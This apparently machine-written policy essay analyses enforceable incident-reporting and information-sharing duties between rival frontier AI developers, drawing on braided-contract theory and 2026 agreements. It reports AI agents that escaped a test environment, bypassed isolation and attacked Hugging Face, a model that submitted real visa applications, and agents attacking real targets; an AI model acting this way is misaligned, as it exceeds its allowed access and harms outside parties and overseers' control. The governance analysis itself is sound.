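# Enforceable process duties for safety cooperation among frontier AI developers

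## What process duties are and what developers have agreed so far

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that in the United States the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It adds that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies compete, but a serious accident at any one of them could hurt the public and the other companies' business, so each has some reason to want safety promises from its competitors. One developer might promise another that its models will be safe, or that it will report any unauthorized access by its models within four business days.

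The promise of safe models is an outcome duty, an obligation to bring about a result. The promise to report is a process duty, an obligation to follow a stated procedure whatever the result. A developer that files every report on time keeps its promise to report even if its models break into a hundred companies, but concealing a single harmless intrusion would break it. Everyone cares about the result, but the case for including process duties in a safety agreement rests on what each side could prove.

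Suppose a rival suspects that a developer has broken a promise that its models are safe, and takes the matter to an arbitrator, a private judge chosen by both companies. Safety has no agreed measure, and most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The model's record of harm doesn't settle the matter, because a harmless record may only mean that nobody has yet tried the wrong request, and even a careful developer can have bad luck. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that the model behind the breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. If OpenAI had promised in June that its models were securely contained, the promise would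 have been false. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have made that promise in good faith. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a report by *The New York Times* that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. An arbitrator would have to decide what the executives knew, how serious the warnings were and what a careful company would have done about them.

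Contract theory describes this difficulty by distinguishing observable information from verifiable information. Information is observable if the parties to an agreement know it, even if they could not prove it to anyone else. It is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court, an arbitrator or another third party at acceptable cost. Suppose a piano teacher gives lessons with half her attention on her phone. She and the pupil both know it, but if the pupil sued to recover the fees, the only solid evidence would be a diary showing that every lesson took place and lasted an hour. The poor teaching is observable but only the attendance is verifiable, so a sensible contract for piano lessons specifies the hours.

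Researchers at rival developers use each other's products and sometimes change employers, so they may come to a well-founded view that a competitor is cutting corners. That view is at best observable information, which rivals have but often cannot prove to an outsider. Compliance with a promise to report is easier to verify, because a message either reached the agreed address by the deadline or did not.

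Even so, the promise to report is only partly verifiable. To show a breach, a rival must prove that the developer sent no report, that a model gained unauthorized access to something, and that the developer knew about it more than four business days ago. A case that Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* shows how hard this can be. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department has its own record of the applications, so an outsider could prove that something happened. It is arguable whether this was unauthorized access, since the form was on a live website and the department said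 nobody had compromised its systems. The four business days would start when Anthropic learned of the applications, and only Anthropic's records would establish that date.

Better drafting would help with some of this. The contract could define access to include any data that a model submits to a live outside system without being instructed to. It could also start the reporting period at a logged event, such as the first entry in the developer's incident tracker, and require the developer to keep the log. Victims and other outsiders can also supply evidence that a report was due. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by breached companies and government evaluators, as well as by AI firms. Better drafting helps little when only the developer ever knew about an incident.

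A developer could also comply in form only, by filing a report on time with nothing useful in it. Even a contract that specifies what a report must contain cannot prescribe candour. This limit is one reason for interest in braided contracts, which make the exchange of information legally enforceable but leave the joint result to trust and repeated dealing.

### Four duties and three tests

Four process duties are plausible candidates for an agreement between frontier developers.

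- **Sharing incidents and near misses:** a developer tells its rivals, within a deadline, about incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or entered systems or data without authorization) and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).
- **Joint evaluation:** a rival, or an outside tester that the rivals have agreed on, tests a developer's model under agreed rules.
- **Notice before capability thresholds:** a developer warns the others before its model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability at which safeguards or duties change.
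- **Escalation:** when someone raises a warning, the developers follow a fixed sequence of steps, contacts and deadlines.

Whether a duty of this kind is worth writing into a contract depends partly on its verifiability, the competitive disadvantage to a firm that complies (in lost time, secrets or reputation, or in legal exposure), and its precedent in other industries. Each is rated high, medium or low.

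| Test | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifiability:** could a party prove a breach to a court or arbitrator at acceptable cost? | Records outside the firm's control settle the matter | The proof is in the firm's own files, so someone needs a right to inspect them | The breach turns on a judgement, or on an event that left no reliable record |
| **Competitive cost:** what does a complying firm lose against its rivals? | Valuable secrets, long delays or serious legal exposure | Noticeable staff time, some embarrassment, limited technical detail | Little beyond paperwork |
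| **Precedent:** has any industry sustained such a duty? | Competitors have kept it up for years, with consequences for a breach | An industry has sustained part of it, or only under orders from the state | No industry has sustained anything close |

The ideal duty is easy to verify, does little competitive harm and has strong precedent. In practice these tests conflict. A report that names the model, the flaw and the exact sequence of events is easier to check than a vague one, but it also reveals more to competitors.

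The competitive disadvantage of complying depends partly on who else complies. If every developer spends a week preparing each report, nobody falls behind. Legal exposure remains even when everyone complies, because the people who sue are usually outsiders. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Plaintiffs' lawyers in a case like that might well want a frank account of a breach that the developer had shared with five competitors.

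Precedent is the weakest of the three as evidence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has compared safety cooperation between AI companies to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Aviation's record shows that rivals can sustain such cooperation under some conditions, but it is evidence about AI only to the extent that the AI industry shares those conditions.

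### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Public promises to share safety information go back to 2023, when fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities (law firm Akin, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). In July of that year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its aims included safety research, best practices and exchanging information with lawmakers, academics and others in the industry (Akin, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*).

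The closest thing to a mutual pact on safety came from the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all of the Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information with one another. The Forum had spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It had also tried some preliminary briefings to alert researchers at other member firms to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the participating members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

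The agreement covers three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" are defects that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members might share the attacker's identity, the method of attack or technical traces of it. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, or autonomous action.

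These categories do not fit the events of 2026 well. The "threats" category concerns outsiders who break into frontier models, whereas at Hugging Face a developer's own agents broke into someone else's systems. A member could probably describe such an event as a weakness in its safeguards or as evidence of a dangerous capability. But incidents have no category of their own, and a contract that required developers to report them would need one.

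The Forum has published more about how members may use the information they receive. The 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security purposes, including improving threat detection, designing safety evaluations, strengthening safeguards and preparing incident response plans. These limits matter because a developer that reveals how someone defeated its safeguards could be put at a competitive disadvantage if the recipient used the information in a sales pitch rather than to repair its own model. Of the terms the Forum has described, the limits on use read most like firm obligations. They bind the company that receives information, while the company that holds it can choose whether to share.

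*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress report from the Frontier Model Forum, says that members have exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says the Forum has also used the agreement to develop resources against cyber and biological risks from "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These resources include evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practice for model outputs. In the May brief, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across the member firms.

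These statements are decent evidence that the channel works and that members use it, but they do not show whether members share information that would embarrass them. The Forum is reporting on its own programme, and it gives no number of exchanges, no breakdown by company and no specific case in which one developer's warning led another to fix something. A member could pass on a few jailbreaks a year and withhold everything serious, and the Forum's published statements would still be accurate.

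As far as outsiders can tell, a rival also has no way to complain. The Frontier Model Forum has described the agreement in its announcement, progress report, brief and overview page (*FMF Information Sharing*), but none of these reproduces the text or mentions a deadline for sharing, a penalty for failing to share or a procedure for disputes. The unpublished text may contain such terms, but the Forum repeatedly calls the agreement "voluntary", which suggests that a penalty for failing to share is unlikely.

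The Forum's reason for keeping information sharing voluntary is also a serious argument against binding duties in general. Its 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous, reciprocal and dependent on trust, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority after a defined event, usually because it must. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and it considers voluntary channels generally better suited to near misses. Companies required to report everything will interpret that requirement as narrowly as they can.

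A process duty between rivals falls partly on each side of that distinction, since it is compulsory like incident reporting and operates between competitors like information sharing. The Forum's warning applies to such a duty, especially when it covers near misses that a company could have kept to itself. The warning is weaker for an intrusion that a victim has already noticed, which will probably become known anyway, so a duty to report it does little to reduce candour.

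### The White House Accord

Over the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. The law did not always require them to. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, though OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, according to GovAI. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

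Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should establish under the Accord:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
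3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

Most of this consists of process duties, and some would be easy to verify, such as whether a company has a board committee or an external auditor under contract. The first layer also contains an outcome duty. The signatories undertake to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as worded in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. At least three of the six had already disclosed incidents of roughly that kind.

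Duball reports that Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. This fairly describes the verifiability problem for models, but it applies less well to a company's procedures. By accepting external auditors, the signatories conceded that outsiders can check at least those procedures.

The Accord, though, commits rival companies to very little toward one another. The reports it calls for go to a company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires Anthropic to tell Google anything. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which comes close to ruling out duties to one another. The exception is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which could in time produce mutual duties. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher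 mentions a timetable for the meetings or what happens if a company doesn't attend.

The Accord has no legal force either. Mascellino writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, also call its contents voluntary commitments, while Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg told reporters the Accord was a start.

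Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI both belong to the Forum and signed the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not Forum members in May. No Chinese developer takes part in either. These gaps matter for competition because a developer that takes on a burdensome duty will first consider which competitors have not. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

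### Other arrangements in 2026

Most of the other arrangements from 2026 connect developers to the government. In August leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review frontier models. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or at what thresholds (Fortune, 2026). In October a new White House task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned a defence official, Emil Michael, to design the disclosure process. At about the same time, federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Hoefer sees such steps as the beginnings of a shared factual record. Federal officials would be the first to see that record, and rival developers might not see any of it.

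Two other efforts do involve cooperation within the industry. In September Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and that collective safety outweighed the need to get an antitrust exemption first. Kitson's report of these remarks, which relays Bloomberg, mentions no contract. Separately, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Alliance is a project of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly inform the parties affected and turn recurring failures into shared controls. It is closer than the Accord to the duty to share incidents and near misses, but it is still a request for comments, and nobody is yet obliged to report to it.

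No binding safety pact between frontier developers appears to have been published by early December 2026. A private one may exist, since the Forum's members have not published the text of their own agreement. That agreement is the most likely starting point for a binding one, because rivals have already signed it and it defines categories of information and limits their use. To turn it into a process duty, the members would have to require sharing rather than just permit it, set a deadline, and name an arbitrator or a new body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to rule on breaches.

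## How braided contracts enforce the sharing of information but not its results

A binding version of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would require its members to share information but not to guarantee any result. Companies in other industries have signed contracts like this since at least the 1990s. A laboratory that a drug company pays to look for an undiscovered compound can't sensibly promise to find it, but it can promise to disclose what it learns, send a monthly report and take disagreements to a named executive.

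In *Contracting for Innovation*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) called this technique "braiding" because it combines terms that a court can enforce with understandings that only the parties can enforce. They had in mind companies that need each other, such as a tractor maker and its engine-parts supplier. Frontier developers don't need each other in that way, and most would probably sell more without the others. Whether the theory applies to them depends on how much it relies on mutual need.

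### Where courts and trust both fail

The theory begins with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, to which people can attach odds, and uncertainty, to which they can't. Gilson, Sabel and Scott, in *Contract, Uncertainty and Innovation*, argue that traditional contracts deal with risk and braided contracts with uncertainty. A shipowner and an insurer can list the things that might happen to a ship and agree who pays for each, but two companies designing a new product can't list what might happen in the same way.

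They could sign a conventional contract anyway, but it would probably cause problems whether its terms were precise or vague. Suppose a buyer orders a custom-built machine at a fixed price, and the cost of building it then rises above what it is worth to the buyer. If the terms are precise, the seller must build the machine anyway or the two must renegotiate, and whichever side has gained the stronger position can exploit the other's dependence to demand more, which economists call a hold-up. If the terms are vague, and the seller has promised only to adjust the design in good faith, it will be tempted to choose the cheapest adjustment, and a judge would struggle to say whether that was good faith.

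*Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2010) describes how companies discipline each other without courts, by refusing to trade with a partner that cheats and telling others about it. Many people also cooperate out of a sense of fairness. In experiments, about half of the subjects don't take advantage of others even when they would gain from it and nobody could punish them. But informal discipline works only if each side can see what the other did and interpret it correctly. That is hard in a complicated project, where a partner who objects to a design may have a good engineering reason or may be stalling for a better price. If the other company guesses wrong and retaliates, the partner retaliates in turn, and the project can collapse.

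In a braided contract, the parties bind themselves only to provide certain kinds of information, at set intervals and in roughly agreed detail, and to follow a set procedure when they disagree. They typically leave decisions to a joint team that must be unanimous, and each company names a senior person to settle what the team can't. Gilson and colleagues call these people contract referees. A referee can find out whether an objection was honest before anyone retaliates. The procedure also puts pressure on the team to resolve problems itself, since employees who keep referring them to their bosses look bad.

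Exchanging information also shows each company, early on and while neither has much at stake, how capable the other is and how it behaves in a disagreement. It makes the partner harder to replace too. After three years of joint work, a company knows whose estimates to believe and how the other side handles bad news, and it would have to learn this again with anyone new. As this switching cost rises on both sides, each has more to lose from being caught cheating. Gilson and colleagues rely on switching costs more than on reputation, because outsiders who see a partnership fail can rarely tell who was at fault.

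Product quality and the fair division of profits then depend on the trust and mutual dependence that the exchange has helped to create, and no court orders either company to deliver a good product.

### What a court could enforce in three contracts

*Contracting for Innovation* analyses three contracts, which differ in how much they leave to the courts.

| Contract | A court could enforce | A court could not enforce |
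|---|---|---|
| **Warner-Lambert and Ligand** (1999, drug research) | Research funding, milestone payments and royalties; monthly reports; Ligand's right to a compound that Warner-Lambert drops | The quality of the research; the honesty of Warner-Lambert's reasons for dropping a compound |
| **Apple and SCI** (1996, computer manufacturing) | Apple's purchases for three years; SCI's duty to pass on discounts; confidentiality | Joint improvement of the products; any purchases after the third year |
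| **Deere and Stanadyne** (2001, engine parts) | Orders that Deere has actually placed | Joint development of new parts; Stanadyne's promise to strive for a high supplier rating |

Warner-Lambert, a large drug company, and Ligand, a much smaller biotech company, wanted drugs that act through the body's estrogen receptors. Ligand would do the research for fifteen months, mostly at Warner-Lambert's expense, and Warner-Lambert could then extend the work by three years. A joint committee with three members from each company directed the research by unanimous vote. Disputes went to Ligand's chief executive and the president of Warner-Lambert's pharmaceutical research division, and only then to court. Each side had to disclose discoveries promptly and keep records the other could inspect.

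A judge could easily establish whether a monthly report had arrived or a royalty payment had been late, but would find it much harder to establish whether Ligand's scientists had tried hard. Warner-Lambert might also pretend to be disappointed with a promising compound so that it could bargain down the royalty, and even Ligand might not be able to tell pretence from honest doubt.

The contract dealt with this without requiring a court to determine Warner-Lambert's motives, which it couldn't verify. If Warner-Lambert declined to develop a compound, Ligand could, with some exceptions, develop it itself or take it to another drug company. A judge would need to know only that Warner-Lambert had declined. AI developers have just as much trouble proving what a rival knew and intended, so they would probably also benefit from attaching fixed consequences to verifiable events.

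When Apple sold SCI a factory in Colorado, it agreed to buy a fixed share of its computers and circuit boards from SCI for three years. The contract required SCI to pass on any discount it received on materials. If SCI failed to do so, Apple could end the whole contract at once, unless the failure was trivial or accidental and SCI promptly corrected it. Gilson and colleagues suggest that the penalty was so severe because the discounts could serve as a test of character. A supplier that keeps a discount may well be cheating in ways that are harder to see. Between AI developers, a routine report with a fixed deadline could work similarly. Missing one deadline might do little harm, but repeated failures would be evidence of how the company treats its more important duties.

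The agreement between Deere, the tractor maker, and Stanadyne obliges neither company to buy or sell anything until Deere places an order. A rating scheme holds the relationship together. Twice a year Deere's evaluators score suppliers on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", a measure of how well they cooperate. Good suppliers rise in rank from "Conditional" to "Partner". Deere can act on what its evaluators observe without proving it to a judge. The Forum's agreement is similarly voluntary, but the Forum has not described any rating of its members, so a member that shares little has no visible rank to lose.

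### Why the penalties should be light

The three professors want courts to punish only bad faith in the process itself, such as refusing outright to share information or secretly passing a partner's information to a competitor. Courts would not penalize honest disagreement, slow progress or a decision to walk away. In a dispute between the drug companies Eli Lilly and Emisphere, Lilly had set up a secret research team that used the results of their joint work for purposes outside the collaboration. The court held that Emisphere could end the contract.

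Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2013), in *Contract and Innovation*, use a 2002 case about watch shops as a model for the size of the penalty. Swatch had given Matterhorn exclusive rights to thirty possible shop sites. Matterhorn was to find good locations among them, and Swatch was to process its applications diligently. Swatch instead delayed several applications and failed to secure the necessary approvals. The court made Swatch pay what Matterhorn had spent investigating the locations in those applications. It refused to award the profits Matterhorn might have made, since Matterhorn might never have opened a shop there.

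Awarding lost profits would have deterred Swatch more strongly, but heavy penalties can crowd out trust. One reason, which Gilson and colleagues trace to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, is that a legal penalty can lead people to treat a duty as a choice between complying and paying. A manager who would have been ashamed to conceal a failure starts to calculate whether concealment is worth the fine. Courts also usually blame one side for a breach, so each company builds a record of having followed the letter of the contract, and its partner learns less from watching it. Finally, heavy penalties make cooperation weaker evidence of good faith, because a company may be cooperating only to avoid ruin.

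The experimental evidence that formal enforcement crowds out voluntary cooperation is considerable but mixed. Several of the studies that Gilson and colleagues cite found this effect. But an experiment by Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004) found that when buyers and sellers had some chance of trading again, enforcing only the verifiable parts of a deal increased cooperation on the rest. This result is more encouraging for braiding. These experiments all involved individuals playing games, and a corporation may behave differently. Gilson and colleagues reply that small teams do the actual work in these partnerships. That is partly right, but a frontier developer's lawyers would also read its incident reports before they went out, and would probably respond to a large potential penalty by removing anything useful. The Forum also warns that fear of liability makes sharing less valuable.

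Penalties can also be too light. The American cotton trade, another of the professors' examples, has tried to set them at a middle level. Cotton merchants and textile mills settle their disputes before an industry board, which awards damages high enough to make it unprofitable to break a contract when prices move, but excludes lost profits. The board also applies the contract's wording strictly and ignores any leniency the parties have shown each other, so a merchant can forgive a late delivery without losing the right to insist that the next one be on time. The board has heard an average of about two cases a year.

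That calm depended on fairly stable prices. When cotton prices swung sharply in 2011, traders reportedly defaulted on around a tenth of contracts, and requests for arbitration were the highest since records began in 2000. Light penalties work best when the gain from cheating is small, and a frontier developer close to a breakthrough might gain a great deal from withholding information.

### How good the evidence is

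Gilson, Sabel and Scott started with twelve contracts, chose three as examples, and said they did not know how representative these were of other partnerships. The contracts came from public filings, in which companies often black out sensitive terms, and the professors did not have Apple's pricing details or Deere's list of parts. Engineers also may not have followed the contracts as written.

Interviews give more direct evidence of what people did. Hadfield and Bozovic, in *Scaffolding* (2016), asked thirty California businesses how they managed an important outside relationship. Twelve of them, all small, did not consider themselves innovative. Their answers were much the same as those the sociologist of law Stewart Macaulay had heard from Wisconsin businesses in the 1960s: they paid little attention to contracts and relied on reputation and the prospect of future business. The other eighteen,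 which described relationships important to innovation, also saw little use for courts, but they wrote detailed contracts, took legal advice and consulted the documents when problems arose. One electronics executive had never expected to end up in court but said, "I cite contracts all the time."

Hadfield and Bozovic explain this by how companies use contracts outside court. In an established trade, people know from custom what counts as good performance. A new field has no such customs, so the contract and the lawyers' reading of it give both sides a shared definition of a breach. A company then knows when it is entitled to end the relationship, and its partner knows that the company knows. Frontier AI lacks settled customs, so developers could disagree in good faith about whether an event like Anthropic's stray visa applications is an incident. A written definition would help even if nobody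 ever enforced it.

This partly supports braiding, since formal documents and informal punishment worked together. It also suggests that the threat of a light court penalty matters less than Gilson and colleagues think. Thirty interviews can't settle that, and an executive who never thinks about courts may still benefit from having a partner who does.

*Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020), by the law professor Matthew Jennejohn, tests the theory on other contracts, with mixed results. One case is how the US Defense Department negotiates for advanced weapons. Normally the department writes a request, and suppliers respond separately. In "alpha contracting", which it introduced at the end of the twentieth century, the department and one chosen supplier draft the request and the proposal together, under a joint committee that passes major disputes up to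 management. The department's own studies concluded that the process builds trust. Jennejohn reasons that the threat of losing future business should be enough to make the two sides cooperate, since they have often worked together for years and expect to do so again. Because they add formal rules anyway, he suggests that rules and trust can strengthen each other.

*The Private Order of Innovation Networks* (Jennejohn 2015) surveyed a wider range of alliance agreements and found less support for the theory, since many had no braiding mechanisms where it predicts them. Jennejohn argues that the theory treats cheating as the only problem, while real partners face several at once and write different clauses for each. Jennejohn also disputes the theory's claim that courts intervene only lightly, arguing that they combine several legal doctrines. Together, these studies are good evidence that companies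 can use binding procedures alongside informal trust, but weaker evidence that exchanging information creates the trust. They cover partners, customers and suppliers, so they leave open what happens between rivals.

### From partners to rivals

Braided contracts are designed for uncertainty, which frontier AI developers also face. Developers can't say exactly what their next models will be able to do or which safeguards will fail, so a contract that listed every danger and its remedy might be out of date by the next release.

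Frontier AI developers have no joint product like the one Ligand and Warner-Lambert were developing. Ligand had the science, while Warner-Lambert had the money and the experience with regulators, so neither was likely to bring a drug to market alone. OpenAI can build and sell a model without Anthropic's help. The developers do hold different information, because each sees the attacks on its own models and the failures in its own tests, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. Shared knowledge of these dangers is the closest thing they have to a joint product. But Ligand would have put its own royalties at risk by holding back its discoveries, whereas a developer that holds back its warnings still has a model to sell and may still receive everyone else's warnings.

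Some competitors cooperate without making anything together. In 2006 contaminated spinach and lettuce caused disease outbreaks in the United States, and growers realized that one careless farm could ruin the market for all of them. According to Gilson and colleagues, the growers' association petitioned California to recognize a safety agreement under a state law that gives such groups antitrust immunity for various purposes. By 2013 the agreement's roughly 120 members accounted for about 99 per cent of the state's leafy greens. Members must identify the points where contamination could enter, record what they do about it, and buy only from farms that comply. A member that breaks the rules can lose the right to use the agreement's official mark, which in effect shuts it out of the trade.

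The lettuce arrangement is the best evidence in the braiding literature that shared exposure to an accident can replace a joint product. It is also evidence that shared exposure is not enough by itself, since state inspectors check the members' compliance and records make it possible to trace a bad leaf to the field where it grew. Gilson and colleagues classify the arrangement separately from braided contracts, which they associate with markets of few participants. Frontier AI has few participants, as in those markets, but its developers share a danger, as in the lettuce trade, so neither model fits exactly.

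The danger is also less widely shared in AI. A shopper who hears about tainted spinach may avoid all spinach, whereas an AI company's customers usually know whose model failed. After the Hugging Face breach, a worried OpenAI customer could switch to Google. An accident bad enough to bring a ban or a harsh new law would hurt every developer, but a small one may benefit the competitors of whoever caused it. Shared danger therefore gives developers a good reason to warn each other about catastrophic risks, but a weaker reason to report small, embarrassing failures, even though these may be early signs of something worse. A developer also bears all the embarrassment of its own report and gets only part of the benefit, so it has more reason to want candour from its rivals than to offer it.

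Switching costs mean something different between competitors. Deere could replace Stanadyne with another supplier, at some expense, but Anthropic didn't choose Google as a competitor and can't replace it. A developer can still lose its place in the exchange, including the incoming warnings and the contacts at other companies who can be reached at night. These become more valuable as the exchange grows, so something like a switching cost can build up. It deters cheating only if the other members are willing to expel a member. Dropping a supplier mainly takes Deere time and effort, but expelling a rival would make the remaining developers less safe, because a developer that no longer hears about a dangerous flaw is more likely to cause the accident they all fear.

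They could reduce this problem by withholding only some of the benefits. A member that breaks its duties might lose access to shared test data and research briefings but still receive urgent warnings. This threat would be more believable than the threat of full expulsion, but it would also be milder, and a wealthy developer could probably reproduce much of what it lost.

Sharing is also more dangerous between rivals. Apple worried that SCI would learn its future plans, which Apple's competitors might find valuable, so the contract let Apple end it immediately after a serious breach of confidentiality. In an agreement between frontier developers, the competitors would receive the information directly. The details that best demonstrate a company's skill and honesty, such as how a model got past its safeguards and what the engineers did next, may also help a rival build a better product. An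 arbitrator could enforce the Forum's limits on use against a company that openly exploited a rival's report, but an engineer who borrowed an idea from it would be hard to detect.

Exchanging information often reveals whether partners in a braided contract are acting in good faith, because a partner that holds back makes visibly slow progress. Between AI developers, silence might mean that nothing has gone wrong or that a company is hiding something. The other developers can tell which when a victim or a government body independently discloses an event, because they can check whether they had already heard about it. A few such checks could build or destroy trust quite quickly, but developers would learn little from them about events that stayed inside one company.

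Shared exposure is enough to get rivals to negotiate but probably not enough to make them honest with each other, so an agreement between frontier developers would have to rely more on its formal terms than Deere and Stanadyne's did. It would need clear definitions to make up for some of the missing custom, and an outsider with access to records to make up for some of the missing trust. Even a light penalty would need careful drafting. Matterhorn could recover what it had spent relying on Swatch, but a developer that never received a report has usually spent nothing in reliance on it, so the contract would have to specify the amount owed.

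In the Warner-Lambert contract, mutual dependence protected Ligand only while the research lasted. Warner-Lambert no longer needed Ligand once it had delivered a compound, so for that stage the lawyers wrote precise rights that took effect automatically. Similarly, an AI developer that believes it is about to pull far ahead of its rivals expects to need their warnings and goodwill much less. The duties that apply near that point should therefore be the most precise in the agreement, with consequences triggered by events a third party can verify.

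## A duty to report incidents to rival developers

When one company's AI model breaks into another company's computers, the victim usually has records of it too. A precise reporting duty therefore suits intrusions better than it suits most other safety failures, which leave evidence only with the developer. The closest thing to a finished text for such a duty is the August 2026 draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance has released for comment.

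Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Apart from Nvidia, these companies are more likely to suffer an intrusion by a frontier model than to cause one, so they would bear little of the burden of reporting. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Alliance. A contract between frontier developers could borrow much of the draft but would have to change several parts of it.

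### What the contract would say

The first clause defines which incidents to report. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE members would report when an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. Members would also report certain near misses.

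The draft adds that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer must report even if it believed its model was attacking a simulation. This rule suits a contract well because the parties can check server logs to see whether the model got in, without having to establish what anyone believed. The trigger about continued probing is weaker because it depends on what the operator suspected. A contract could use a logged alert instead.

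A contract should also define "without authorization." In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave AI agents internet access during a test. Some of the agents then took hostile action against real people and organizations, as the programmer Willison (2026) recounts on a blog. The institute had authorized the internet access, but none of the targets had agreed to be attacked. The definition should state that only the owner of an outside system can authorize access to it.

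The next clause covers what counts as the developer's knowledge. Outside contractors run many of these tests, so a developer could truthfully say it didn't know about an incident that its contractor had found. The contract should treat a contractor's knowledge as the developer's own. The reporting period should start at the first logged suspicion, because a company can take as long as it likes to confirm one. US securities rules have this problem. Since 2023 they have given listed companies four business days to disclose a serious cyberattack, but the period starts only when the company decides that the attack is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, a standard open to lengthy legal dispute.

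Under SAFE, the report goes to the exchange, where government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". A rival might learn about an incident only later, through the exchange's general advice. A contract between five or six developers could instead require each report to go to a named security contact at every other company, through a neutral intermediary that records when it arrived. Sending one report to several recipients is simple enough. Carnegie Mellon University describes a website, FLARE-AI, where anyone can fill in one form about an AI flaw or incident and have it sent to developers, government agencies and incident databases.

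Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give the draft's full timetable:

- **As soon as possible:** the member notifies the affected organization.
- **Within 72 hours:** it notifies customers of a credible data exposure.
- **Within four business days:** it sends SAFE an initial confidential report.
- **Within 30 days:** it publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
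- **Within 90 days:** it provides an update on repairs.

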